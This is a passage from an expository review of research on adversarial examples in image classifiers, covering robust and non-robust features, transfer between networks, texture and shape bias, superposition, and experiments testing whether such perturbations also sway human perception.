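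To check whether their network had learned from the visible content or from the faint features added by the attack, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against the shifted labels, which the visible content would have taught it to give. The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test pictures, the true label for 43.7%, and some other label for the remaining 40% or so. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the fixed-target set, the pattern reversed, to 65.5% shifted labels and 5.8% true ones. An attack on a robust network can add little that is both faint and predictive, so the network trained on that set had little to learn from except the visible content.

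Other researchers have confirmed the main result but not its size. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained true-label accuracy of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target version with larger attacks and a smaller network. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, the new network gave the true label for 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%. With a total distance of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. All of these true-label scores are too high for a network that had learned only visible features. Engstrom and colleagues also argue that the networks favour non-robust features over robust ones, but that depends on the set-up, since the network in the 8/255 version followed the visible content more often.

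### How much leaks through robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how far a slight correlation between robust features and the new labels could explain the random-target result. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features, because the robustness of a linear score can be proved. Goh then trained new linear classifiers on the two relabelled sets using only those features. On the original test pictures, they scored 23.5% after training with random targets and 6.8% after training with fixed targets, compared with 10% for guessing.

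So robust features account for part of the random-target result. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a deep network can use robust features more complicated than ten weighted sums. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests.

With fixed targets, the score fell below the 10% expected by chance, as it should if the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh proved the features robust only up to a distance of 0.25, half of what the attack was allowed, but if the attack had reversed them, the fixed-target score would have risen above 10%.

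### Learning from wrong labels without an attack

A network can perhaps learn from wrong labels whenever another trained network assigned them. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network for only two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of the test pictures correctly. Wallace then used it to label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on the clothing with those labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

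Wallace concludes that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation, in which a new model learns from an old model's outputs and so recovers what the old one had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree but say this is equivalent to their own claim. Their result holds when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network must be learning the same features rather than copying the old weights.

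Another difference is that visible features can explain Wallace's result on natural mistakes, whereas in the fixed-target set they count against the right answer. A half-trained network may call a horse a frog because the background is green, and green is visibly more common in pictures of frogs. Wallace's result does show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not enough, by itself, to establish that the useful patterns were invisible.

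*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains the relabelling result by superposition. An attack activates overlapping features that are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn from them. This explanation differs from the one by Ilyas and colleagues on why the attack works, but in both, the altered pixels carry useful information.

### Examples that do not transfer

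Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn similar non-robust features, and they tested this explanation with five architectures. They trained each on the relabelled fixed-target set, made by attacking a ResNet-50 (a common image classifier), and measured its accuracy on the original test pictures. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that scored higher after training on the fixed-target set were also fooled more often, and the pattern held when they counted only cases where the normally trained network gave the attack's target class. Five architectures are a small sample, but the results could easily have contradicted the explanation.

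The non-transferring examples of Nakkiran test the same link from the other side. An ordinary attack lowers the loss L(f, x, t) of the network f for the target class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where the fᵢ are ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and y is the true class. The second term rewards changes that leave the other ten networks convinced of the right answer. An attack of this kind has to find something peculiar to f.

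| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | New network trained on the examples: true labels | Same network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, distance 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

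Nearly every picture had such an example. The new networks in the second column were not among the ten in the formula, so the attack's effect was not specific to those ten. A network trained on these examples learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, so it scored well below chance on the true labels.

These results are a serious objection to distillation as a full explanation. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the attacked network agrees with every label in this experiment too, so if agreement were enough, the new network should have recovered the attacked network's abilities. The results also strengthen the link between transfer and useful features, because removing transfer also removed the useful features.

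A toy problem shows that a network can be fragile even when no faint pattern in the data predicts the label. Nakkiran made all-black and all-white pictures, added some pixel noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds even under very large attacks. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training pictures, including the mislabelled ones. A shift of 0.01 on the scale used for the pictures then changed its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility here came from memorising the mislabelled pictures.

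### How widely useful the features are

Both experiments with relabelled pictures measure usefulness by supervised learning alone. Li and colleagues tried three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise from a picture. They built robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the filter method described above. After training a network by each method, they fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation. With the robustified pictures, accuracy was at least 79% of what the same method achieved with the originals, but with the non-robust pictures it fell as low as 31%.

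They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from networks trained without labels. Non-robust pictures made with a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 19% under supervised learning. This result is harder to dismiss than the failure of label-free methods to learn patterns that matter mainly for predicting labels, because the supervised network had the labels and still made little use of the patterns the contrastive network had learned. Whether a network learns a pattern evidently depends on how the network is trained as well as how predictive the pattern is. Engstrom and colleagues had already raised a similar possibility, that certain features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

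Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred easily between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a supervised network and a contrastive one, even when the architecture was the same. The attack method accounted for some of the poor transfer. When they attacked through the full contrastive loss, accuracy on the classification task dropped only from 79% to 70%, but a simplified version of that attack reduced it to 33%. Features can still explain transfer, but only between models that have learned in similar ways.

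For the use of such systems, it matters more whether the features go on working when conditions change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical pictures. The retrained networks reached 59% on nine kinds of tissue image, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on X-rays with or without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They did not run a fixed-target version, so robust features may have contributed to these scores. (If the target for the X-rays always differed from the true class, two classes leave only one possibility, and that set was a fixed-target set in effect.)

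Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on pictures degraded by, for example, blur, noise and file compression. On the tissue images, ordinary training gave higher accuracy when the pictures were clean (89% against 76%) but lower accuracy when they were degraded (25% against 46%). Four of the five datasets showed the same reversal. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. But blur and compression can happen in a clinic, unlike pixel noise designed to fool a network, so these results are better evidence of how the networks would perform in use than any of the accuracies measured under attack.

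A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on particular pictures, even unaltered ones. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. In one pair, only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 pictures, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 to faint cues that point to the wrong class, and found that removing fine detail let it classify 32% of them correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected those pictures for being ones the ordinary network got wrong, so any change could only improve its score.

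### Telling the two kinds of example apart

The two kinds of adversarial example look the same to a person, so Crawford and colleagues devised a way to tell them apart. They use the term "adversarial bug" for an example that works without adding or removing any predictive feature of the data. Their method is to ask other networks. For each network under attack, they train four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights, and average the probabilities that the four give to each class. The score for an attacked picture is

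distance between the ensemble's answers to the original and the attacked picture ÷ average distance between its answers to ordinary pictures of the two classes

They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the ensemble's outputs for a typical dog and a typical cat are 0.8 apart, while its outputs for one dog before and after an attack toward "cat" are 0.04 apart. The score is 0.04/0.8, or 0.05, so the example is probably a bug. A score near 1 would mean the attack changed the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the dog with a cat.

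Two checks support the score. Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's experiment and found that training on non-transferring examples gave only 11.3% accuracy on the original test pictures with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. They also altered both kinds of adversarial example with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. A network trained on such changes should rely on patterns that survive them. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones did, while 85.7% went back to the label of the source picture.

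That contrast is between two extremes. The attack that made the non-transferring examples also pushed four other networks toward the true class, which probably strengthened the picture's real evidence for that class. Once a crop or rotation disturbs the fragile part of the perturbation, that evidence would naturally determine the prediction. Bugs found by an ordinary attack may not revert to the true class as readily.

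Crawford and colleagues next scored the successful examples from ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. In the table, examples that score below 0.10 count as bugs. This is the loosest of their three cut-offs, and they expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

| Limit per value | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarially trained: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained: bugs among successful attacks |
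|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Very small attacks mostly find bugs, while larger ones increasingly find features. The 0.2% at 8/255 reflects what an ordinary attack happens to find. It doesn't show that bugs have become rare, because Nakkiran's attack, with the same limit, found a non-transferring example for almost every picture.

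Sharpness-aware minimisation offers separate evidence that there are two weaknesses. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. In the same test at 3/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. But an attacker still needed an average distance of 0.38 to alter the features that networks share, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The method seems to remove many of the bugs but leave the features as fragile as before.

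The score defines feature use by the effect on other networks, which is a form of transfer, so using it to prove that shared features cause transfer would be circular. The retraining experiments are the independent evidence for that claim. The score would also classify a real pattern as a bug if only one of several networks had learned it. Crawford and colleagues add that the method may fail when training runs differ a lot.

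### Why the robustified set protects so little

Under attacks that could change each value in a picture by up to 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Crawford and colleagues got 61.6% of pictures right. A network trained in the ordinary way on their robustified set got 2.0%. This is consistent with the 48.2% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because their attack was much smaller. Changing each of 3,072 values by up to 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about seven times the 0.25 in the earlier test. At 3/255, the network trained on the robustified set still scored 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one.

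Li and colleagues concluded from a similar gap that robust features are not enough for robustness. Using AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, they measured 19% accuracy at a distance of 0.5. This is a little below the 21.9% in the original experiment, so the protection is real but small. It also depends on training details unrelated to the theory, since accuracy fell to 8% without random flips and crops.

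Even if the robustified set failed to protect against bugs, they could not explain most of the gap, because Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255. Most of the attacks exploited features, so the network had learned non-robust features from a set that was supposed to contain hardly any. When the researchers used this network as the filter for another set, the pictures resembled those of the non-robust control.

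A possible reason is that the two kinds of feature cannot be cleanly separated. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust ones. Consistent with this, they found that adversarial examples made with robust classifiers transfer better to other networks than those made with ordinary classifiers. If an ear consists partly of fine texture, a picture that preserves the ear also preserves texture, and ordinary training can use either. A data set can make some features more predictive than others without determining how a network computes them.

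### What one adversarial example can show

If a classifier reads one altered photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, this proves that the classifier changes its answer when that picture changes in that way. It does not by itself reveal a feature of stop signs or speed limits, because the same classifier almost certainly has bugs that alterations within the same size limit can trigger.

The first control needed is to show the altered picture to several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If their probabilities barely change, the example is probably peculiar to one network and reveals little about the patterns in the data. If the probabilities shift toward "speed limit", the alteration affects something the networks share. The probabilities are worth checking as well as the final answers, because a single failure to transfer is weak evidence of a bug.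 Only about half of Nakkiran's ordinary examples at the 8/255 limit made a new network give the target class, although Crawford and colleagues counted almost none as bugs at that limit.

An adversarial example that transfers to another network does not show whether the pattern both networks respond to predicts the label in ordinary photographs. To find out, the engineer would have to attack thousands of training pictures using fixed target labels, train a new network on the results and test it on unaltered signs. A good score would show that the attacks as a group exploit predictive patterns, but it would not identify those patterns or show that the original example exploits one.

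## Experiments that identify which features a perturbation exploits

To identify the patterns that attacks exploit, researchers change one property they can describe, such as a picture's fine detail or texture, and see whether the network's answer changes. Another method forces the attack to produce something a person can recognise.

### Removing the fine detail

Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness. Slow waves, which repeat only a few times across the picture, make up the broad areas of light and dark, while fast waves make up sharp edges and fine texture. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a Fourier transform, which computes the strength of every wave, to separate slow waves from fast ones in CIFAR-10 pictures. They put the waves that repeat at most r times across the original into one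 picture and the rest into another. At 32 by 32 pixels, the first picture keeps about 5% of the waves when r = 4 and about 43% when r = 12.

Wang and colleagues show eight test images, each split at r = 12 into a low-frequency and a high-frequency version. A ResNet-18 recognises the original and the high-frequency version, which a person can hardly make out, but misclassifies the low-frequency version, which looks almost the same as the original. These examples prove that a network can depend on detail people barely see, but because Wang and colleagues selected them, they don't prove that it usually does.

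They also trained networks on one part of each picture and tested them on complete pictures:

| r | Trained on slow waves (up to r) | Trained on fast waves (above r) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The near-chance accuracy in the right-hand column (guessing scores 10%) understates how useful the fast waves are, because the test pictures contained strong slow waves that were absent from that column's training data. Measuring what fast waves predict would require testing on fast waves alone.

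Fine detail also seems to explain only part of what attacks do. An adversarially trained network has smoother first-layer filters than an ordinary one, and smooth filters let through less fine detail. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed the filters of an ordinary network without retraining it. Against a many-step attack that could change each value by up to 0.03 (about 8/255), smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training did better, with 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on unaltered pictures. Smoothing is crude and damages the network in other ways, but it should have helped more if attacks worked mainly through fine detail.

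Attacks can also work without high-frequency noise. Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* describes a defence called Defense-GAN, which redrew each picture without this noise. It worked until another team beat it by warping pictures on a larger scale.

### Setting texture against shape

Texture is a more specific candidate than fine detail. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which texture and shape come from different classes, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 pictures in 16 classes. All four networks in the main comparison had classified every source picture correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined picture could not be due to the network failing to recognize the original. People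 saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose a class.

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81% |

Shape bias counts only the answers that match a picture's shape or its texture. A network that gives the shape for 10 pictures, the texture for 30 and something else for 60 scores 25%, the same as a network that gives the shape for 25 and the texture for 75. This matters here because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

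The last row of the table suggests that much of the preference for texture comes from the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot piece together an outline, yet its top five predictions included the right class for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On that version, the patch network's top-five accuracy was 10%, while a full ResNet-50 learned to use shape. This ResNet-50 was also more accurate than one trained on the original images when pictures had added noise or altered contrast, though less accurate when they were blurred.

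*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the claim that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture. Its experiments suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of forcing a choice between them. By this measure, convolutional networks (the type Geirhos and colleagues tested) rely mostly on local shape, and newer designs such as vision transformers can rely on it much less. The features a model uses also depend on the subject of the images. Models for medical images rely on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

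One reason for the disagreement may be that the conflicting pictures don't fully separate texture from shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture also contains outlines. Some of the textures that Geirhos and colleagues used for man-made objects were pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network that classifies such a picture as "bottle" may be responding to the shape of the small bottles.

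Training can also shift the score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports more shape-based classification after training modelled on the development of human sight. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image models mostly followed texture on small pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, while models trained with language guidance relied much more on shape. That result may not extend to large vision-language models that answer questions about photographs, since their training is very different.

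Experiments with pictures such as a cat with elephant skin give only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. A network's answer to such a picture shows which cues it relies on when they visibly conflict, but an invisible change of 8/255 of the pixel range may exploit something else.

### Patches that a person can describe

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, start from the attack. Since ordinary perturbations look like noise, they limited the attacker to things that an image generator can draw. Their generator, BigGAN, turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the attacker changes numbers inside the generator instead of changing pixels directly. The basic patch attack works like this:

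1. Generate a patch that covers one sixteenth of a picture.
2. Alter its colour, sharpness, angle and perspective at random, and paste it at a random place in a randomly chosen photograph.
3. Measure how far the network under attack is from giving the target class, and add a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
4. Adjust the numbers inside the generator to lower the total, and repeat.

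The patch has to work in many photographs and positions, so it cannot depend on the details of any one photograph. It also does not work simply by being a small picture of the target. When Casper and colleagues shrank real photographs of the target class and pasted them in, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. Some patches still worked when printed. The ten strongest of 100, photographed beside nine objects such as a banana and a backpack, produced an average confidence of 31% in the target class, though results varied widely.

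In one experiment, Casper and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. An ordinary pixel-level patch was a jumble of fine patterns, but the generator's patch contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network would classify a bee alongside colourful balls as a fly. To test this with a real object that has coloured circles, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

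That last step tests the hypothesis, which would otherwise be only an interpretation of the patch. People easily find familiar shapes in odd pictures, and a patch with visible circles could get its whole effect from a faint pattern hidden among them. But nobody has optimised the pixels in a photograph of a traffic light against the network. If a hidden pattern had caused the patch's effect, pasting in the traffic light should not have changed the network's classification from bee to fly.

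The severity of the test is harder to judge. For most pairs of classes, including this one, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects, and they show the six pictures out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most. Suppose any irrelevant object, pasted in at random, made the network classify 5% of bee pictures as flies. A given object would then have about a 4% chance of succeeding on six or more of the 50 pictures, but the chance that at least one of ten objects would do so is about 32%. A stronger test would fix the object in advance, paste in other objects of the same size as a control, and report the results for all 50 pictures. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept.

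The circles also seem to depend on the starting class being a bee. Patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different, and when Casper and colleagues generated pictures to maximise the network's output for "fly" alone, they found little that resembled a traffic light. An attack that takes the starting class into account can therefore find a weakness that a picture of the network's "typical fly" would not reveal. Similarly, their elephant patches suggested that adding something blue to an Indian elephant would make the network call it African.

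This method finds weaknesses that people can describe because it searches only changes that an image generator can produce. It doesn't explain imperceptible perturbations, which may fool the model on the same image of a bee for a different reason.

### Noise that alters meaningful parts

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer and colleagues argue that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the data set. A perturbation that people can't see may therefore still act on something they would recognise.

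Suppose a whisker one pixel wide is 0.05 brighter than the fur around it. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can darken the whisker and brighten the fur, which changes the contrast by 0.063 and leaves the whisker slightly darker than the fur. If the attacker does this to hundreds of hairs, the perturbation viewed on its own looks like noise, with thin streaks and no outline of a cat, even though it altered the cat's whiskers and fur.

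Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled adversarial pictures and tested them on robustified pictures, in which only robust patterns should still predict the class. If non-robust features responded only to quirks separate from those patterns, the networks should have done no better than chance, and those trained with fixed wrong labels should have done worse.

With the most robust network they used for rebuilding, the fixed-label network scored 13.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 23.7% on nine groups of ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the ImageNet one is hard to dismiss. However, Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features, so some separate quirks may have survived the rebuilding. The result favours entanglement, but it would be more convincing if the test pictures had fewer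 of these features.

Springer and colleagues also found that networks agree more on larger patterns than on the small parts of those patterns. An ordinary network correctly classified 79.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures when the pictures had been rebuilt through a slightly robust network, but only 58.3% when they had been rebuilt through another ordinary network. This would make sense if a dog has many details that identify it and each network learns to use different ones.

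### Features that share directions

When a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition, noise can also act through features unrelated to either class. Suppose a network must represent the evidence for four classes in only two dimensions. It stores truck and frog as opposite ends of one axis, and car and ship as opposite ends of the other. The score for truck is then the evidence for truck minus the evidence for frog, and the score for car is the evidence for car minus the evidence for ship.

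| | Evidence: truck | Evidence: car | Evidence: frog | Evidence: ship | Truck score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After changes of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The evidence still favours truck, but the network now outputs "car". Half of the shift came from frog and ship. A network with four dimensions would have compared 0.5 with 0.4 and correctly output "truck".

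Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on artificial tasks of this kind in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The attacks closely matched the pattern of changes that the geometry predicts, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded once a network had a dimension for every class. Transfer between networks also depended on the geometry. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data let networks arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

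They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, in line with the overlaps between the classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other eight classes averaged 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten.

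The strong result comes from an unusual network, which classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. In a network without the narrow layer, trained with the weakest regularisation that Stevinson and colleagues tried, the correlation was 0.14. Attacks still succeed on such networks, so overlap between classes in the final layer probably isn't the main reason they work. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but to test that, researchers must first discover what the features in those layers are.

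*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* looks for superposition in real networks with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into separate features. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But robust networks may be easier to reconstruct because they have dropped faint features, whether or not those features overlapped with others. Researchers cannot yet vary superposition in a real network to see what happens, as they can in toy models. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), likewise cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition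 causes the weakness.

Superposition also makes the bee example harder to interpret. The traffic light may have worked because coloured round things are more common in training photographs of flies, or because the network happens to store coloured circles in a direction that overlaps with "fly". The paste test gives the same result either way, but counting coloured circles in the training photographs would help to tell which explanation is right.

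### Discovery or artefact

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks the same question about science in general. If a network predicts well from a pattern that people cannot see, has it discovered something about the world, or is the pattern an artefact of processing? The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Some patterns that people cannot see predict the right label in new pictures.
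2. Random noise in the training data would not do so, so these patterns are not mere noise.
3. A pattern can predict well and still be an artefact.
4. A pattern can be invisible to people and still be real.
5. Neither predictive success nor invisibility therefore settles the matter, and we need to know how the pattern arises.

The retraining experiments support the first two steps for many adversarial examples, but not all. A new network learned nothing useful when trained on the examples that Nakkiran built not to transfer.

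Buckner's example of the third is lens flare. A flare in a photograph is good evidence of where the light was, but most of its appearance comes from the lens. Another example comes from a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. During that stay, the aura perfectly predicted cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

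A simple defence of the fourth step is that some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Buckner also draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we expect the next one to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped our sense of which things are similar, because tracking those similarities helped our ancestors. That gives us some reason to trust the features we notice, but much less reason to reject the ones we don't, especially in subjects such as protein folding that our ancestors never had to deal with.

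The conclusion seems right to me only if we add, as Buckner does, that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams put lens flares into *Star Trek* deliberately, so there they are part of the intended image.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell artefacts from discoveries. One is to trace a pattern to its cause. Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in early generated pictures to the way the generators enlarged an image, then found ways to reduce them. Another is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern. The evidence is mixed for non-robust features, which carry over between architectures but often not between training methods. Agreement between similar networks is also weak evidence of a discovery, because similar networks can produce the same artefact.

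The most informative test is to intervene. Medicine that stopped a person's aura, for example, would change what they saw but not the forest they were looking at. Buckner thinks successful intervention would be strong evidence that a feature is real, but that it may be too strict a requirement to impose on every science. Editing a photograph's pixels can change a network's answer but not the photographed animal, so the experimenter has to change the object or the equipment used to photograph it.

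A classifier might recognise stop signs partly by a faint grain in the photographs. To find the grain's source, engineers could photograph the same signs after changing only the camera, then after changing only the signs' reflective coating. If replacing the coating removes the grain, the grain is a property of the signs. If changing the camera removes it, the grain may have predicted the label only because most of the training photographs of stop signs came from the original camera. If careful measurement finds no grain in any of the photographs, but networks of one design still respond as if it were there, the most likely source of the response is those networks' own processing.

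## Experiments that show the same images to people

The claim that an adversarial example would not fool a person is about people, but most research on adversarial examples does not measure people's responses. Usually the researchers look at the altered picture themselves and notice nothing odd. Because they already know the right answer and can look for as long as they like, they could easily miss a slight pull toward the wrong one. Even the "human" figure in the comparison of perceptual manifolds came from a set of photographs. When experimenters do test people, the results depend heavily on how long people may look and which answers they may give.

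### Brief glimpses

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, relied on adversarial examples transferring from networks to people. They gave each of ten networks a filter that blurs a picture away from its centre, much as the eye does, and then attacked all ten at once. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

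| Condition | Example for the choice between cat and dog |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | A photograph of a dog |
| Adversarial | The dog, altered so that networks answer "cat" |
| Flipped control | The dog, with the same alteration turned upside down before being added |
| Neither class | A photograph of something else, altered toward "cat" or "dog" |

The flipped alteration is exactly as large as the adversarial one but no longer lines up with the picture. Two networks not used in the attack misclassified 57% to 89% of the adversarial pictures, depending on the classes. The flipped alterations changed their classifications on at most 1.5% of pictures.

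People made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on flipped controls, though the result for spiders and snakes was borderline (p = 0.05). When a picture showed neither class, people chose the class the attack targeted more than half the time in all three pairs. If the alterations had only made the pictures harder to see, they would not have favoured either wrong answer.

The effect was much smaller than in networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same pairs of classes and also 38 participants, so they probably used the same data rather than running a replication. They found 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the flipped control. The alterations were also large by the standards of the field, changing each value by up to 32 brightness steps.

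Elsayed and colleagues kept only adversarial pictures that fooled all ten networks, or at least seven when the picture showed neither class. This selection should have removed most of the "bugs" that Crawford and colleagues identified, so the result is evidence about patterns that many networks share.

Elsayed and colleagues kept the viewing time short because, with unlimited time, people would get nearly every picture right, and a slight pull toward the wrong class would not show up as errors. Brief viewing also leaves less time for signals to travel back from later to earlier stages of the visual system, which makes human vision more like the one-way networks used in the attack. But the result therefore applies only to brief viewing. They say that their alterations generally did not fool people who had no time limit, although their evidence for the altered spider they highlight was an email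 survey of 13 participants. The signals that travel back may protect people, or people may have different weaknesses that attacks on one-way networks do not find.

### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues measured a slight effect on people's judgements without rushing them. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, side by side and asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so the visible content could not favour either one. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with about 390 people, and limited the change to each pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps.

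| The two copies | Another possible reason for people's choice | Average preference for the predicted copy |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | One copy may simply be sharper | 53–55% |
| Another object altered toward "cat", and the same alteration mirrored left to right | One copy may look more distorted | 55–57% |
| Another object altered toward "cat", and the same object altered toward "truck" | The question is strange, so people may interpret it differently | 55–57% |

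The third version is the most convincing because people's choices changed when the question alternated between "cat" and "truck", even though the pair of pictures stayed the same. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures would not explain this change.

With a limit of two brightness steps, people in this version chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the alteration decides the answer on some trials and the rest are random guesses, it decides 4% of trials for people and about 71% for the network. When people classified single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 steps. An omelette altered toward "cat" therefore still looks like an omelette, and the alteration affects people's choices only when the visible content doesn't determine the answer.

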